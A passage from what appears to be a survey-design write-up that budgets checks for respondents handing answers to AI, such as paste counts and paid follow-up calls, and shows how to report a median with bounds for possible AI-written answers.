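| Records | A count of pastes and time away from the page, disclosed in advance and used only for totals | Some people may decline to take part |
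| Last page | A question about AI use that doesn't affect payment | Under a minute per person |
| Follow-up calls | A 20-minute call with 40 randomly chosen respondents about how they reached their answers, for $100 each | $4,000 and about 40 hours |

The payments come to $29,000 and the staff time to about 150 hours, not counting the analysis. If none of the 40 people on the calls turned out to have delegated, the team could rule out a rate above about 7% with 95% confidence. This assumes that people who delegated were as willing as others to take the call, and that once on it they would either admit to delegating or be unable to explain their answers. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the team should still report results for *c* = 10%.

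With 500 answers sorted by size, the limits for *c* = 10% are roughly the 225th and 275th answers. The published result might read: "The median answer was 5%. If AI wrote up to 10% of the answers, the median human answer was between 4% and 10%." This range doesn't include ordinary sampling error, which for 500 answers covers about the 46th to the 54th percentile.

A team with less money should cut the number of respondents before it cuts the checks on them. With 250 respondents, the range of sampling error would run from about the 44th to the 56th percentile, only slightly wider than with the full sample. The team would save $12,500 in payments, more than three times the cost of the follow-up calls.
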